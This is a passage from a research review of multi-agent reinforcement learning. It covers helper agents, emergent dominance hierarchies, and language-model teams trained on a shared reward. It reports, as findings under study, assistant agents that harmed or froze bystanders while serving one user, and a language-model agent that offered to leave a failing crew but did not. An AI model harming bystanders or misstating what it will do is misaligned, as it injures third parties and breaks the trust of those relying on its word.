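*Training an Interactive Helper* (Woodward, Finn and Hausman, 2019) is an early example. Two agents moved along a row of five cells while 20 objects appeared one at a time at the ends. The objects came in two classes, one good (worth 1) and one bad (worth −1). Only one agent, the prime, could observe which class was good, so the helper had to infer this from the prime's behaviour.

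Both agents trained on the prime's reward, which counted the objects that either agent collected and subtracted 0.1 for every step in which the prime moved. The helper's moves carried no penalty. The table separates the movement penalty from the value of the objects, assuming that all the actions counted were moves.

| Average per episode | Prime alone | Prime with helper |
|---|---|---|
| Prime's actions | 29.48 | 3.98 |
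| Value of objects | 8.94 | 9.69 |
| Movement penalty | 2.95 | 0.40 |
| Reward | 5.99 | 9.29 |

Of the 3.30 rise in reward, 0.75 came from better collecting and 2.55, more than three quarters, came from the prime moving less. Woodward and colleagues included the movement penalty to make delegation easy to see, so the reward encouraged the prime to be inactive.

The prime gradually learned to leave the collecting to the helper. At first it collected good objects itself, then both agents collected them, and finally the helper did nearly all the collecting. After training, the prime would leave a good object next to it and wait for the helper to cross the grid. Early in the episode, the prime's behavior still showed the helper which class of object was good. The prime collected the first object if it was good. Otherwise it stayed still, and the helper inferred from this that the other class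 was good.

A follow-up, *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (Woodward, Finn and Hausman, 2019), gave the agents ten steps to collect objects on a five-by-five grid. The researchers ran the task once without a movement penalty and once with a penalty of 0.4 for each move by the helped agent, now called the principal.

| | Total reward alone | Total reward with helper | Part due to the principal | Part due to the helper |
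|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4.0 | 4.6 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| Penalty of 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 3.2 |

When the principal could move without penalty, it remained the main collector. When its movement was penalized, the helper did nearly everything. If the helper could also observe which objects to collect, the penalized principal contributed nothing, which suggests that most of its remaining activity had been communication. The principal therefore stopped working when its own work was penalized and the helper's was not, rather than whenever it had help.

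Delegating this way is efficient under the reward. Each move the helper makes instead of the principal avoids a penalty of 0.4, and both agents benefit because they train on the same total. In the Samaritan's dilemma, by contrast, the recipient's idleness lowers the total and the helper bears the loss. The efficiency here depends on the helper's moves carrying no penalty. If they were penalized equally, waiting for the helper to cross the grid would often be wasteful.

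Efficient delegation can still create dependence. An agent that has delegated a task can do it again if its helper disappears, whereas a dependent agent has lost the skill or never learned it. The prime could collect objects earlier in training, but thousands of later updates may have overwritten that ability. The helper was always present, so the prime was never rewarded for keeping the skill. Woodward and colleagues compared the prime with one trained alone from the start, which shows what the helper added but not whether the helped prime could still collect objects by itself. Removing the helper after training, as suggested for the idle slow agent in the foraging example, would test this.

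The follow-up also tested the helper with ten people, who had no movement penalty. They averaged 3.8 alone and 4.2 with the helper, of which they earned 2.9 themselves. The helper pursued the wrong kind of fruit in 12% of games. When Woodward and colleagues excluded those games, the average with the helper rose to 4.7, about what the helper achieved with the agent it had trained with. Each person played only 20 games with the helper and 20 without, too few to show whether people would lose a skill by relying on it.

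### Harm to bystanders

A helper that gives weight to only one agent has no reason to avoid harming others. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using a five-by-five grid with a user, an assistant and a bystander. The user and bystander each walked towards their own goals but could not pass through boxes, which the assistant could move. The assistant trained either to increase the user's empowerment or to help the user reach a goal the assistant had inferred. Neither objective gave any weight to the bystander.

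Yang and colleagues measured harm as how far the bystander's empowerment fell below its level with an assistant that acts at random. They estimated empowerment by trying each possible first action, moving everyone at random for two more steps, and checking how much the first action affected where the agent ended up. They tested 100 generated layouts for each of four types of assistant. The table shows how often the bystander lost empowerment.

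| What the assistant can do | Trained on the user's empowerment | Trained on the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Yang and colleagues' evidence is unusual because they varied both the assistant's ability and what its reward depended on. The two objectives produced similar rates when the assistant could only move nearby boxes, but clearly different rates when it could do more. More ability didn't always mean more harm, and they suggest that an assistant able to move any box can often help the user without getting in the bystander's way.

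The power to freeze the bystander had opposite effects under the two objectives. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze it to stop them. The other assistant had less reason to freeze the bystander, because the calculation of the user's empowerment already assumed that the bystander would move at random.

The assistants harmed the bystander in several ways. One assistant, which could push boxes but not pull them, pushed some towards the bystander's goal and then stayed on that goal for the rest of the episode. This looks like hovering, but around a place that mattered to the bystander, whom the assistant wasn't helping. Another arranged boxes to form a narrow passage and stood in it. In a third layout, the bystander began trapped in a corner, and the assistant left the bystander there because freeing it wouldn't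 help the user.

That last case shows how much the results depend on what the assistant is compared with. An assistant that moves boxes at random will sometimes free a trapped bystander by accident, so one that leaves the box alone counts as harmful, even though the bystander is no worse off than with no assistant. The definition also counts any fall in empowerment, however small. If Yang and colleagues set no minimum, random variation alone could produce rates near 50%, and most of the table would be weak evidence of systematic harm. The 96% rate is much harder to explain this way, and the freezing shows a clear mechanism.

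The layouts weren't typical of grids, because the program chose ones where the user started in a confined space with boxes nearby, which gave the assistant something useful to do. The bystander followed a fixed planning rule, so it couldn't learn to avoid the assistant or negotiate with the user.

Yang and colleagues tested an obvious remedy, training the assistant on the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment in 110 further layouts. In 106 of these, the assistant that considered only the user had reduced the bystander's empowerment. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. Across the 106 layouts, the bystander's reward rose and the user's fell.

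Weighting the bystander less than the user, instead of equally, might have harmed the user less. The joint objective also requires the assistant to know what actions each bystander can take, which becomes less realistic as more people share the space.

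## Dominance and dependency hierarchies

Ranks can form among learning agents even when rank is not part of their rewards. In a dominance hierarchy, lower-ranked agents give way to higher-ranked ones. A dependency hierarchy ranks agents by how strongly their actions depend on what the others do. The agent that the others adjust to most is at the top. The main experiment on each kind used agents with equal abilities and never varied the reward weights. Evidence about unequal abilities comes mostly from models of animals.

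### A pecking order among identical agents

Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, based their experiment on Chicken, a game in which two players each choose "hawk" or "dove". In their version, Chicken Coop, six agents are split into random pairs every episode, and each pair plays one round. Choosing hawk or dove is the agents' only action; they don't look for food or physically fight. A payoff table gives each agent's reward.

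| | Opponent plays dove | Opponent plays hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays dove | 0 | −2 |
| Agent plays hawk | 5 | −10 |

Every agent trained only on its own reward, so any ranking formed without reward sharing. An agent observed only its opponent's identity, a number from 0 to 5, not its strength or past behaviour. Each agent had its own neural network and trained only with the other five.

With these rewards, hawk is the better choice if the opponent plays hawk less than 5/13 of the time, or about 38%. Two untrained agents that choose at random both play hawk more often than that, so both start to back down. If one backs down faster, the other soon does better by returning to hawk, and from then on the first does best by always yielding. A small early difference can therefore determine which agent yields.

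Other experiments with two equal agents found the same split. In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020), two simple learners played Chicken, and one came to yield every time while the other never did. Small differences in their initial parameters determined which one yielded. Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025), in *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves*, trained two agents to cross a grid without colliding. One learned to walk straight across, and the other learned to wait or step aside. The agent that happened to reach its goal first in training became the one that walked straight.

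Rachum and colleagues measured an agent's aggressiveness towards an opponent as the fraction of their rounds in which it played hawk. One agent dominated another if its aggressiveness was higher by more than 0.55. All 300 trained populations settled into a hierarchy. Of the 248 different hierarchies, only 17 contained a cycle, where A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A. No hierarchy appeared in more than three populations.

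These figures suggest that chance decided which agents became dominant. Six agents can be ranked in 720 ways. If each cyclic hierarchy appeared only once, the other 283 populations formed 231 different linear hierarchies. If each population's ranking were random, we would expect about 234.

Chance doesn't explain why the rankings were so linear, though. If independent coin flips had decided which agent dominated in each of the 15 pairs among six agents, only about 2% of the hierarchies would have been free of cycles, compared with about 94% in the experiment. An agent's result against one opponent must have affected its results against the rest. Rachum and colleagues don't test why, but each agent used a single network for all its opponents, so learning to play hawk against one probably made it more likely to play hawk against the others.

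The hierarchy also depended on agents recognising each other. When Rachum and colleagues replaced the opponent's number with a random one more often, the gaps in aggressiveness between agents shrank. An agent that can't tell its opponents apart has to treat them all alike, which rules out a full ranking of six. The rewards would still allow two classes, because if two agents always played hawk and four always played dove, none of the six could gain by switching.

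In preliminary experiments with higher learning rates, agents held a rank for a while and then moved to another. Whether ranks stayed stable therefore depended partly on how fast the agents learned.

### Measuring how linear a ranking is

Researchers usually measure linearity by checking every set of three agents for cycles. If relationships point in random directions, a quarter of the sets will be cyclic, so a score of 75% without cycles is no better than chance. *Hierarchical development of dominance through the winner-loser effect and socio-spatial structure* (van Haeringen and Hemelrijk, 2022) therefore uses a measure that compares the proportion of sets without cycles with the proportion expected in a random network.

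They measure steepness separately. For each agent, they take the fraction of contests it wins against each of the others and average these fractions. They then rank the agents by this average and fit a line to the averages, as the despotic index does with food. In a linear ranking of six where the higher-ranked agent always wins, the line drops by 0.2 at each rank. If the higher-ranked agent wins only 60% of the time, the drop is 0.04, though the ranking is just as linear.

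Rachum and colleagues also calculate "rank linearity", the probability that a single agent holds a given rank instead of several agents sharing it in a cycle. They compared 30 populations of 12 agents with 20 groups of 12 mice. Among both the agents and the mice, the top and bottom ranks were least likely to be part of a cycle.

The similarity between the agents' results and the mice's is weak evidence that they form ranks in similar ways, because the researchers chose the learning rate that made the results most alike. A cycle also takes up at least three neighbouring ranks, so a rank at either end has fewer chances to be in one.

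### Enforcing a ranking and passing it on

A subordinate that plays hawk against a dominant agent usually gets −10 instead of −2. Rachum and colleagues call this enforcement, because it punishes any agent that deviates from the hierarchy. The dominant agent plays hawk whenever it sees the subordinate's number. It has no record of what its opponent did before, so it isn't reacting to disobedience.

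Enforcement also lowers the dominant agent's reward, from 5 to −10. If the subordinate kept playing hawk, the dominant agent would eventually do better by yielding. The ranking lasts because the subordinate usually yields first.

To test whether a ranking could persist after its members were replaced, Rachum and colleagues moved up to four agents from a trained population into a new one and filled the remaining places with untrained agents. Each newcomer took the number of the agent it replaced. The researchers then trained the newcomers and counted how many of the relationships among them had the same direction as in the old population, compared with the half expected by chance.

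With only two experienced agents and four newcomers, the median match was 80%. The experienced agents never showed newcomers how to treat each other, but they still played hawk or dove against each number as before. Both experienced agents yielded to a newcomer with a formerly high-ranking number, which probably made it more aggressive towards the other newcomers too.

A simple calculation supports this explanation. In a linear ranking, two experienced agents divide the newcomers into groups ranked above both, between them or below both. On average, half of all pairs of newcomers fall into different groups. If those pairs recover their old relationship and the rest settle theirs by chance, the match averages 75%, close to the reported median.

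The newcomers' ranks therefore came from how others treated their numbers, and had nothing to do with their own abilities.

### Who leads when three agents push a box

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective*, studied dependency instead of dominance. Three agents pushed a box around obstacles to a target. They had the same abilities and differed only in where they started: one directly below the box, one to its left and one to its right. Each agent had its own policy network and could observe the others' positions and velocities.

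At every step, the agents received 50 times the distance the box had moved towards the target. They also received 1,000 for reaching the target and a bonus of 50 for pushing the box, and lost 50 for collisions or leaving the area. In the first layout, moving the box straight to the target earned only about 83 in distance reward, less than the bonus for two pushes. The reward therefore strongly encouraged contact with the box, but it had no term for leading or following.

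Chen and colleagues measured dependence by asking how much an agent's action would change if another agent's state changed slightly. For agents i and j, this is the gradient

∇_ij = ∂π_i / ∂O_j

where π_i is agent i's policy and O_j is the part of its observation that describes agent j. An agent's net dependency value is

D_i = Σ_j (|∇_ji| − |∇_ij|)

where the sum covers the other agents. The value is high if the others respond strongly to agent i while it responds little to them.

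Suppose the sensitivities at one step are as follows, with invented numbers.

| | To agent 1's state | To agent 2's state | To agent 3's state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's action | – | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Agent 2's action | 0.6 | – | 0.3 |
| Agent 3's action | 0.5 | 0.4 | – |

The other agents' sensitivity to agent 1 adds up to 1.1, and agent 1's sensitivity to them adds up to 0.3, so D_1 is 0.8. The same calculation gives −0.3 for agent 2 and −0.5 for agent 3. The three values always add up to zero. Chen and colleagues call the agent with the highest value the leader.

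The leader changed during the task:

| Task | First push | Getting past the obstacles | Final push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target at top left, two obstacles | Middle agent | Right-hand agent | Middle agent |
| Target at top right, two obstacles | Middle agent | Left-hand agent | Middle agent |
| Target straight ahead, box passes left of one obstacle | Middle agent | Left-hand agent | Middle agent |
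| Target straight ahead, box passes right of one obstacle | Middle agent | Right-hand agent | Middle agent |

The agents' positions explain much of this pattern. The middle agent starts directly behind the box and can push it straight ahead. Moving the box to the left requires a push from the right, so it makes sense that the right-hand agent mattered most when the target was at top left.

Chance also had a large effect. Chen and colleagues repeated each task with six random seeds, which set the networks' initial values. With the target at top left, the middle agent led throughout three of the six runs, and the leader changed during the other three. Both patterns also appeared in the other two tasks.

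Chen and colleagues conclude that rank comes from "Talent" (an agent's starting position and initial network) and "Effort" (learning) within an "Environment". They credit effort for the right-hand agent's rise from last place to first during a single run. But that run took place after training, when the policies were no longer learning. The agent rose because the box had reached a place where the others' policies responded more to that agent's position. Learning produced those policies, but it can't explain a change of leader within the run.

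The measure also has weaknesses. Chen and colleagues count any difference in dependency values as a hierarchy, without a minimum like the 0.55 in Chicken Coop. Three untrained networks would almost certainly have unequal values too, and the paper doesn't compare trained agents with untrained ones. An agent might also respond strongly to another just to avoid bumping into it, since collisions carry a penalty of 50. One could test whether the other two agents rely on the supposed leader by hiding its position from them after training and counting how often the box still arrives.

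*Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* (2026) also found that leadership shifted, though its agents had a different task. Initially identical agents predicted how a shared canvas would change. Some copied those that were predicting better at a given moment, because copying was easier than producing their own predictions. The study attributes leadership to the state of the canvas rather than to any lasting quality of the leader.

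### When abilities differ

The best evidence that stronger learners rise in a hierarchy comes from a model of animals. *Reproductive skew, fighting costs and winner–loser effects in social dominance evolution* (Leimar and Bshary, 2022) simulated groups of eight individuals that differed in fighting ability. Each individual used reinforcement learning to decide whether to be aggressive or submissive towards each opponent, and had a noisy impression of which of the two was stronger. Traits such as learning speed evolved over thousands of generations.

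The correlation between rank and fighting ability was 0.85 to 0.89 in most versions. It fell to 0.75 to 0.80 when only the top individual gained extra offspring from its rank, since the others then had little reason to fight over the remaining places. Most pairs settled their relationship in their first contest. These results concern ability alone, because no individual's reward included another's.

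A hierarchy formed only if fighting carried a risk of injury or death. When Leimar and Bshary removed both risks, individuals kept fighting, and how many offspring they had no longer depended on their ability. The same should happen in Chicken Coop. If two hawks got −1 each instead of −10, playing hawk would be the better choice against any opponent, and no agent would give way.

Early luck can have the same effect as a difference in ability. Van Haeringen and Hemelrijk used DomWorld, a model in which agents follow fixed rules instead of learning from rewards. An agent's chance of winning a fight is its share of the pair's combined fighting power, and each result changes both agents' power. If two agents start with a power of 1 each and the intensity of aggression is also set to 1, the winner of their first fight rises to 1.5 and the loser falls to 0.5. The winner then has a 75% chance of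 winning their next fight.

With four agents per group, van Haeringen and Hemelrijk's model reproduced many patterns found in groups of four hens, including very linear rankings. They adjusted the aggression setting to produce that linearity, so the match isn't independent evidence. The resemblance to hens weakened when they removed either the effect of past wins or the agents' positions in space. In the full model, losers tend to flee to the edge of the group, where they meet dominant agents less often and have fewer chances to overturn the order.

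Winning a fight doesn't have to lead to a higher rank. *A Game-Theoretical Winner and Loser Model of Dominance Hierarchy Formation* describes earlier work by van Doorn and colleagues on individuals of identical ability. In one stable outcome, the familiar one, past winners became more aggressive and past losers less so. In another, the loser of a fight took the higher position.

Differences in ability may also have to keep reappearing for a hierarchy to last. In *From Cooperation to Hierarchy*, Mao and Tino (2026) simulated a population of agents that foraged in groups of three, reproduced and died. In each group, a more able agent was more likely to become the "speaker" that the others followed. Mao and Tino varied how much ability differed at the start and how much it mutated between generations.

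The measure of hierarchy was trophic incoherence, which is 0 if everyone follows agents exactly one level above them and about 1 if following has no overall direction. With very little mutation, incoherence stayed above 0.9 regardless of how much the first generation varied. With strong mutation, it fell below 0.45 in nearly all runs. Initial differences mainly affected how the hierarchy began.

The inheritance rule probably explains this. Without mutation, a child's ability lies 95% of the way from the weaker parent's to the stronger parent's, so initial differences soon fade. The model's rules also make high-ability agents more likely to lead, so it can't show whether learning agents would choose to follow them.

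Among language models that received no training for the task, deference depends on both assigned rank and ability. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) describes pairs in which one model was labelled a senior expert and the other a junior trainee. When the models were identical, the junior deferred more. When the stronger model was the senior, it deferred 37% of the time and its partner 78%. When the weaker model was the senior, both deferred about 75% of the time and the labels had no effect.

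*Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) found that when language models chose their own connections, the stronger models became central in some applications. In others, they stayed at the edge of the network or weaker models became central.

### What uneven reward weights might add

In the foraging example, the slow agent gave way if it put enough weight on the fast agent's reward, or if it could expect to lose more than it gained by contesting the food. Chicken Coop meets the second condition, since fighting a committed hawk always brings less reward than yielding. The weight each agent puts on the other's reward could still affect who yields, by changing how easily each backs down.

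If an agent in Chicken Coop puts a weight of w on its opponent's reward, hawk is the better choice as long as the opponent plays hawk less often than

(5 − 2w) / (13 + 13w)

A selfish agent backs down once its opponent plays hawk more than 38% of the time. At w = 0.5, this threshold falls to 21%.

Lower ability can have almost the same effect. Suppose a slow agent gains only 2, instead of 5, from playing hawk against a dove. Even if it is selfish, it backs down above 20%. In the table's predictions for two agents, A and B, the one that backs down less easily usually becomes dominant.

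| | A backs down above | B backs down above | Predicted dominant agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ability, both selfish | 38% | 38% | Either |
| Equal ability, A weights B's reward at 0.5 | 21% | 38% | B |
| A fast and B slow, both selfish | 38% | 20% | A |
| A fast and B slow, A weights B's reward at 0.5 | 22% | 20% | Either, with a slight edge to A |

In the last row, the weight almost cancels the advantage in ability. An experimenter who found no consistent ranking there might wrongly conclude that neither the weight nor ability mattered. The table also suggests that one-way sharing by fast agents would make rankings harder to predict from ability.

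Full sharing, where each agent weights the other's rewards equally with its own, wouldn't necessarily remove ranks. One hawk and one dove earn 3 between them, while two doves earn nothing, so two fully sharing agents still do best if one of them yields, though neither has a reason to care which. If two doves earned 2 each, their total would be 4, and both agents would play dove.

These predictions are untested. No published experiment appears to have trained agents in a dominance game with uneven reward weights, and Rachum's list of papers includes no dominance experiment after the 2024 one.

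*Stubborn* (Rachum, Nakar and Mirsky, 2023), an earlier experiment, gives reason for caution. Two agents chose between two prizes, with only noisy estimates of their values. The agents earned nothing until they agreed on a prize, and then each received its full value. When their estimates were equally accurate, the longer one agent insisted, the more likely the other was to give in.

The researchers had first tried giving one agent more accurate estimates than the other. Both agents would have gained if the less accurate one had always yielded, but they didn't learn this convention. This is one of the few tests that combine unequal ability with full sharing, and it suggests that agents may fail to learn deference even when it benefits both.

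Other driving research, like the merging simulations described earlier, concerns how much weight cars give to others' rewards rather than lasting ranks among them. *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022) applies a similar reward to a car that may have to yield to a pedestrian. *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2022) reports that traffic as a whole does best when cars are neither purely selfish nor purely altruistic.

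Uneven weights could also give an agent different ranks in the dominance and dependency hierarchies. A fast agent that trains on a slow agent's reward has to track where the slow agent is and whether it needs help, so the fast agent's actions depend heavily on the slow agent's state. The slow agent could then be the leader by Chen and colleagues' measure, even if it stepped aside whenever the two met at food.

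## Language-model teams trained on a collective reward

Most of the agents described so far learned one small game from scratch. Researchers now also train teams of large language models, which can already write code, search the web and hold a conversation. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained such teams on a single shared reward and studied how the agents came to treat each other. Offers of help became much more common, and teams increasingly hired a lead engineer. The experiment varied neither the reward weights nor the agents' abilities, so it does not show which part of the setup caused these changes.

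### One reward for the whole team

Each team starts with one agent, the CEO. It reads the task, decides how many specialists to hire, up to eight, and writes a job title and description for each. It can hire and fire at any time. The agents share files, a message board and an archive of longer documents, and each can read everything a teammate has read or written. All run on the same 120-billion-parameter model, Avalon-M1-Mini, so they differ only in their instructions, their tools and what they have seen.

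During training, 16 teams attempt the same task. The training program adds up each team's reward, whichever agent earned it, and compares the total with the average for the 16. The result, called the advantage, is positive for teams that did better than average. Training then makes everything the agents in those teams wrote a little more likely, and does the opposite for teams that did worse. Every entry in the weight matrix is therefore 1. Training makes no attempt at credit assignment, so a specialist that wrote only faulty code for a successful team gets the same credit as the one that repaired it.

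Teams also had a deadline, which rose from 2 hours at the start of training to just over 5 hours at the end, 200 steps later. They kept whatever reward they had earned by the deadline. A separate penalty applied to teams that hired fewer specialists than they were allowed. Hiring was therefore not emergent, but no reward term was based on job titles or helping.

### Counting offers of help

Zarov and colleagues measured helping as the share of rollouts (complete attempts at a task) in which a specialist's reasoning included planning or offering help to a teammate. They included only teams with at least two specialists. The share rose from 10% at the start of training to about 60% near the end, and later offers were often more specific. In a task about betting on American football, one specialist looked in the shared files for a model that a teammate was supposed to be building, found nothing,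 and wrote to ask how it was going and offer help.

Part of the increase comes from longer rollouts, since a rollout counts if it contains at least one offer. The average rollout lasted 1.3 hours early in training and 2.5 hours by the end. If the chance of an offer per hour had stayed the same, the share would have risen from 10% to only about 18%. The mix of tasks also changed, because the program favoured those where rewards were changing fastest, and this could explain some of the rest.

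The count of offers also doesn't measure how much the teammate benefited, because it doesn't record whether the teammate accepted, whether the specialist did the work or whether the work was any good. An agent can offer to do something and then not do it, as happened in one of the tests that Zarov and colleagues ran on the trained model. Eight simulated crew members were running out of air, and two had to leave for the others to survive. In one run, an agent chosen by lot wrote "Happy to go if the group thinks I should" but was still aboard when the air ran out.

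Helping in the sense used here requires a return for each agent, which is hard to define for these teams. The environments attach each reward to the action that triggered it, but this identifies only the agent that submitted the work, not those that did it. A more practical test would be to block messages between specialists in some rollouts and measure how much the team's total reward drops.

Some of the help was clearly useful. In a mathematics task, an agent hired as a critic found a counterexample to a teammate's lemma, and the team submitted a different proof that got full marks. The share of teams with at least one such review rose from 40% to 67%. But reviews could be wrong. In a chemistry task, an analyst "corrected" a colleague's accurate reading of a molecule's structure.

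Teamwork as a whole seems to have added little to the average benchmark score. Zarov and colleagues compared teams of up to eight specialists with eight agents that worked separately. The same model then chose one of the separate agents' answers. Over 14 benchmarks, the teams led by less than a point on average. They did much better on some tasks that agents could divide up, leading by 11.8 points on a benchmark of professional work. The more general advantage was speed, since teams reached similar scores in less than 60% of the time. Any benefit from the offers of help is probably also mostly in speed.

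### Why teams hired leads

In 15 environments where teams built software from scratch, lead engineers made up about 1% of hires for the first 80 training steps and 11% by the end, which is nearly one lead in a team of eight specialists. On EdgeBench, a set of research and engineering tasks kept out of training, the share of hires with "lead" in their title rose from about 2% to 8.2%. Early in training, every specialist typically reported to the CEO. Later, the CEO often hired a lead to build the first version of the program, which the others then extended.

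Zarov and colleagues explain this by the cost of communication. Suppose each link between two agents takes up a fraction c of each one's time. In a team of n agents, the average share of time spent on communication is then:

- c(n − 1) if everyone talks to everyone
- 2c(n − 1)/n if each agent below the top talks only to its own manager and to any agents it manages

With nine agents and c at 5%, the two formulas give 40% and 9%. In the trained teams, coordination took 12% of working time when the CEO could hire one specialist, 27% with four and 30% with eight. The second formula fits this flattening curve well, and the first fits worse than a horizontal line. The result depends partly on counting all use of the shared archive as coordination.

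This supports the idea that the teams avoided talking to everyone, but it doesn't explain why they had leads. A team in which every specialist reports to the CEO also has only n − 1 links, so adding a lead between them saves no links. A lead can reduce the demands on the CEO's attention, because the CEO in a team of nine would otherwise be linked to all eight other agents. Zarov and colleagues make a related argument, taken from organisational economics, that managers reduce the load on those above them by summarising.

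The CEOs' behaviour fits this. They read the lead's record 25 times as often as other specialists' records, and they looked at those other specialists 89% less than CEOs without a lead looked at comparable specialists.

The leads didn't behave much like managers, though. They took about twice as many actions that directly produced work as other specialists, and only 6.5% of their actions were coordination, compared with 31% for the others. Specialists read the lead's record 15 times as often as they read each other's. Zarov and colleagues compare this to the "surgical team" described by the software engineer Fred Brooks, in which one person builds and the rest support them.

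That comparison suggests another reason for hiring leads. When several agents each build a component, the components have to fit together, and using a single builder avoids much of this problem. Over training, the share of opening plans that divided the building work by component fell from 71% to 36%, while the share with one main builder, supported by testers and reviewers, rose from 22% to 49%.

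A lead would probably rank high in a dependency hierarchy, since the others' work depends on its code. Nothing shows dominance, such as teammates giving way to the lead over something both wanted. The CEO assigns the lead its position when hiring, whereas the agents in Chicken Coop won theirs from one another. Equally able agents take unequal roles, as Grupen's pursuers did under mutual reward.

### Rival causes

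Zarov and colleagues changed several things at once and did not test the effect of removing each one. They had no baseline of teams trained on individual rewards, and they lacked the computing power to train a single agent on the same tasks for comparison.

| Possible cause | How it could increase helping or leads | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Collective reward | Every agent gains from a teammate's progress | Reward each agent only for its own work |
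| Time limit | Work left unfinished at the deadline earns nothing | Remove the limit |
| Preset CEO | Every team already has a boss who assigns roles | Start with agents of equal standing |
| Shared model | Training in one role changes behaviour in all the others | Give each role its own model |
| Human writing | The model has read about lead engineers and polite colleagues | Start from models trained on different text |

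The time limit and the collective reward probably work together to encourage helping. Suppose a program takes ten hours of work, with seven assigned to one specialist and three to another. With a five-hour limit, they finish eight hours' worth if each does only its own part. If the second specialist takes over two hours of the first one's work, they finish everything. Without the limit, they finish everything either way, so the collective reward gives the second specialist no reason to help. Between 35% and 50% of the actual rollouts reached the limit.

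This example also shows that an agent could offer to take over work without a collective reward. If agents earned reward only for the work they did themselves, the second specialist would still want the extra two hours. An offer to check or repair a teammate's code would be better evidence of the collective reward's effect, because the teammate would get the credit. The published count doesn't separate the two kinds of offer. The penalty for hiring too few specialists may have increased both kinds, since a team larger than the task needs will have agents with time to spare.

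The model itself must have changed, because the share of leads rose on EdgeBench too, where the time limit was always 12 hours. Elsewhere, the rising limit could also have made leads more useful, since longer projects have more to coordinate. Zarov and colleagues give no comparable figure for offers of help.

They name the preset CEO and the influence of human writing as possible sources of bias. Before the reinforcement learning, they also trained the model on examples from another language model, which they limited to 38,374 to reduce bias. They cite a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 in which a hierarchy formed without any further training. A hundred agents with only messaging tools were working on formal proofs, and about a dozen became sub-leads between the main lead and the rest. The same model's team stayed flat on a different task. A middle layer can evidently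 form without collective training during the task, though such training may make one more common.

Sharing a model explains helping less well than sharing a reward does. When agents share a model, a habit learned in one role can spread to every other role. But if each agent were rewarded only for its own results, training would still not favour a specialist that spent its time on another agent's work.

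Zarov and colleagues tested the model in several other games during training and found mixed evidence that the collective reward had made it more cooperative in general. In a stag hunt, eight agents each chose between a small guaranteed reward and a larger one that required at least six of them to join in. The share that tried for the larger reward fell from 98% to 56%, and agents increasingly mentioned the safety of the guaranteed reward in their reasoning. In a game where agents contributed to a common pot, they gave 49% of what they had at step 50, 81% at step 100, 31% at step 150 and 51% at the end. When they could punish each other, contributions stayed above 90% throughout.

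Zarov and colleagues present the changes in how agents treated each other as a demonstration that the method is useful for studying collective behaviour. They don't claim that the same changes would appear in every run of this kind. That caution seems right, since the results come from one training run and other experiments on reward sharing have varied widely between runs.

Some people think group reward teaches models to give up their own score for other models, while others think such models simply follow their instructions. Avalon-M1 can't settle the question, because its specialists have no score of their own to give up and the CEO writes their instructions.

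### Dividing credit between a coordinator and its subagents

Other systems give agents unequal credit. In these, a coordinator assigns tasks to subagents, which usually work in isolation and return a report. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the Kimi Team's technical report on its model, describes a method called PARL that trains only the coordinator. The subagents are frozen copies of earlier versions of the model, and the coordinator treats their reports as part of its environment. The Kimi Team chose this because whether the final answer is correct doesn't show how well each subagent did, and because training the coordinator and subagents together tended to be unstable.

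The coordinator's reward has three terms:

R = λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish + r_perf

The first term rewards the coordinator for creating subagents, because otherwise the coordinator tended to do everything itself. That alone would encourage it to create many subagents with nothing useful to do, so the second term rewards completed subtasks. The last term scores the final result. λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training. Delegation is therefore partly designed here, as hiring is in Avalon-M1.

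Frozen subagents can't learn to help anyone, so any improvement has to come from how the coordinator uses them. The Kimi Team reports that on broad searches its system scored 79.0% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 72.8% for a single agent, and finished up to 4.5 times as fast. It doesn't report any effects on helping.

Hong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Deep Research*, trained both sides with a method called M-GRPO. The coordinator and the subagent started as copies of the same model, but each then learned separately. They also had different tools, since only the subagent could search the web. The coordinator's reward was 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right format. The subagent's was:

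R = 0.1 · format + 0.4 · coordinator's correctness + 0.5 · quality of its own work

Another language model judged the quality. This is one-way sharing, but here the subagent, the subordinate, is rewarded partly for the coordinator's success. The coordinator benefits from the subagent's work only if it leads to a better answer. Hong and colleagues chose the balance between 0.4 and 0.5 carefully, because too much weight on the final answer would penalise good work whenever the coordinator failed for some other reason, and too little would let the subagent raise its quality score without contributing to the answer.

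Training both agents gave better results on all three benchmarks than training only the coordinator. But this comparison varies whether the subagent learns at all, not how much weight it puts on the coordinator's success, so the gain may have come from the subagent getting better at searching. Hong and colleagues don't report effects on helping.

*From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces LEAD-RL, which keeps a common team advantage but filters it for each subagent. A judge rates every report as helpful, neutral or harmful, based on the report's evidence and the correct answer. A helpful report is never penalised when the team fails, and a harmful one gets no credit when the team succeeds. If the judge is less than 80% confident, the report counts as neutral and gets the ordinary team credit.

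The next table compares the credit a subagent receives under the four methods. The team advantage is +1 or −1. For M-GRPO, correctness and quality are each 0 or 1, and the credit is the reward minus its average, assuming all four cases are equally common. Only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| Outcome | PARL | Avalon-M1 | M-GRPO | LEAD-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good report, team succeeds | None | +1 | +0.45 | +1 |
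| Bad report, team succeeds | None | +1 | −0.05 | 0 |
| Good report, team fails | None | −1 | +0.05 | 0 |
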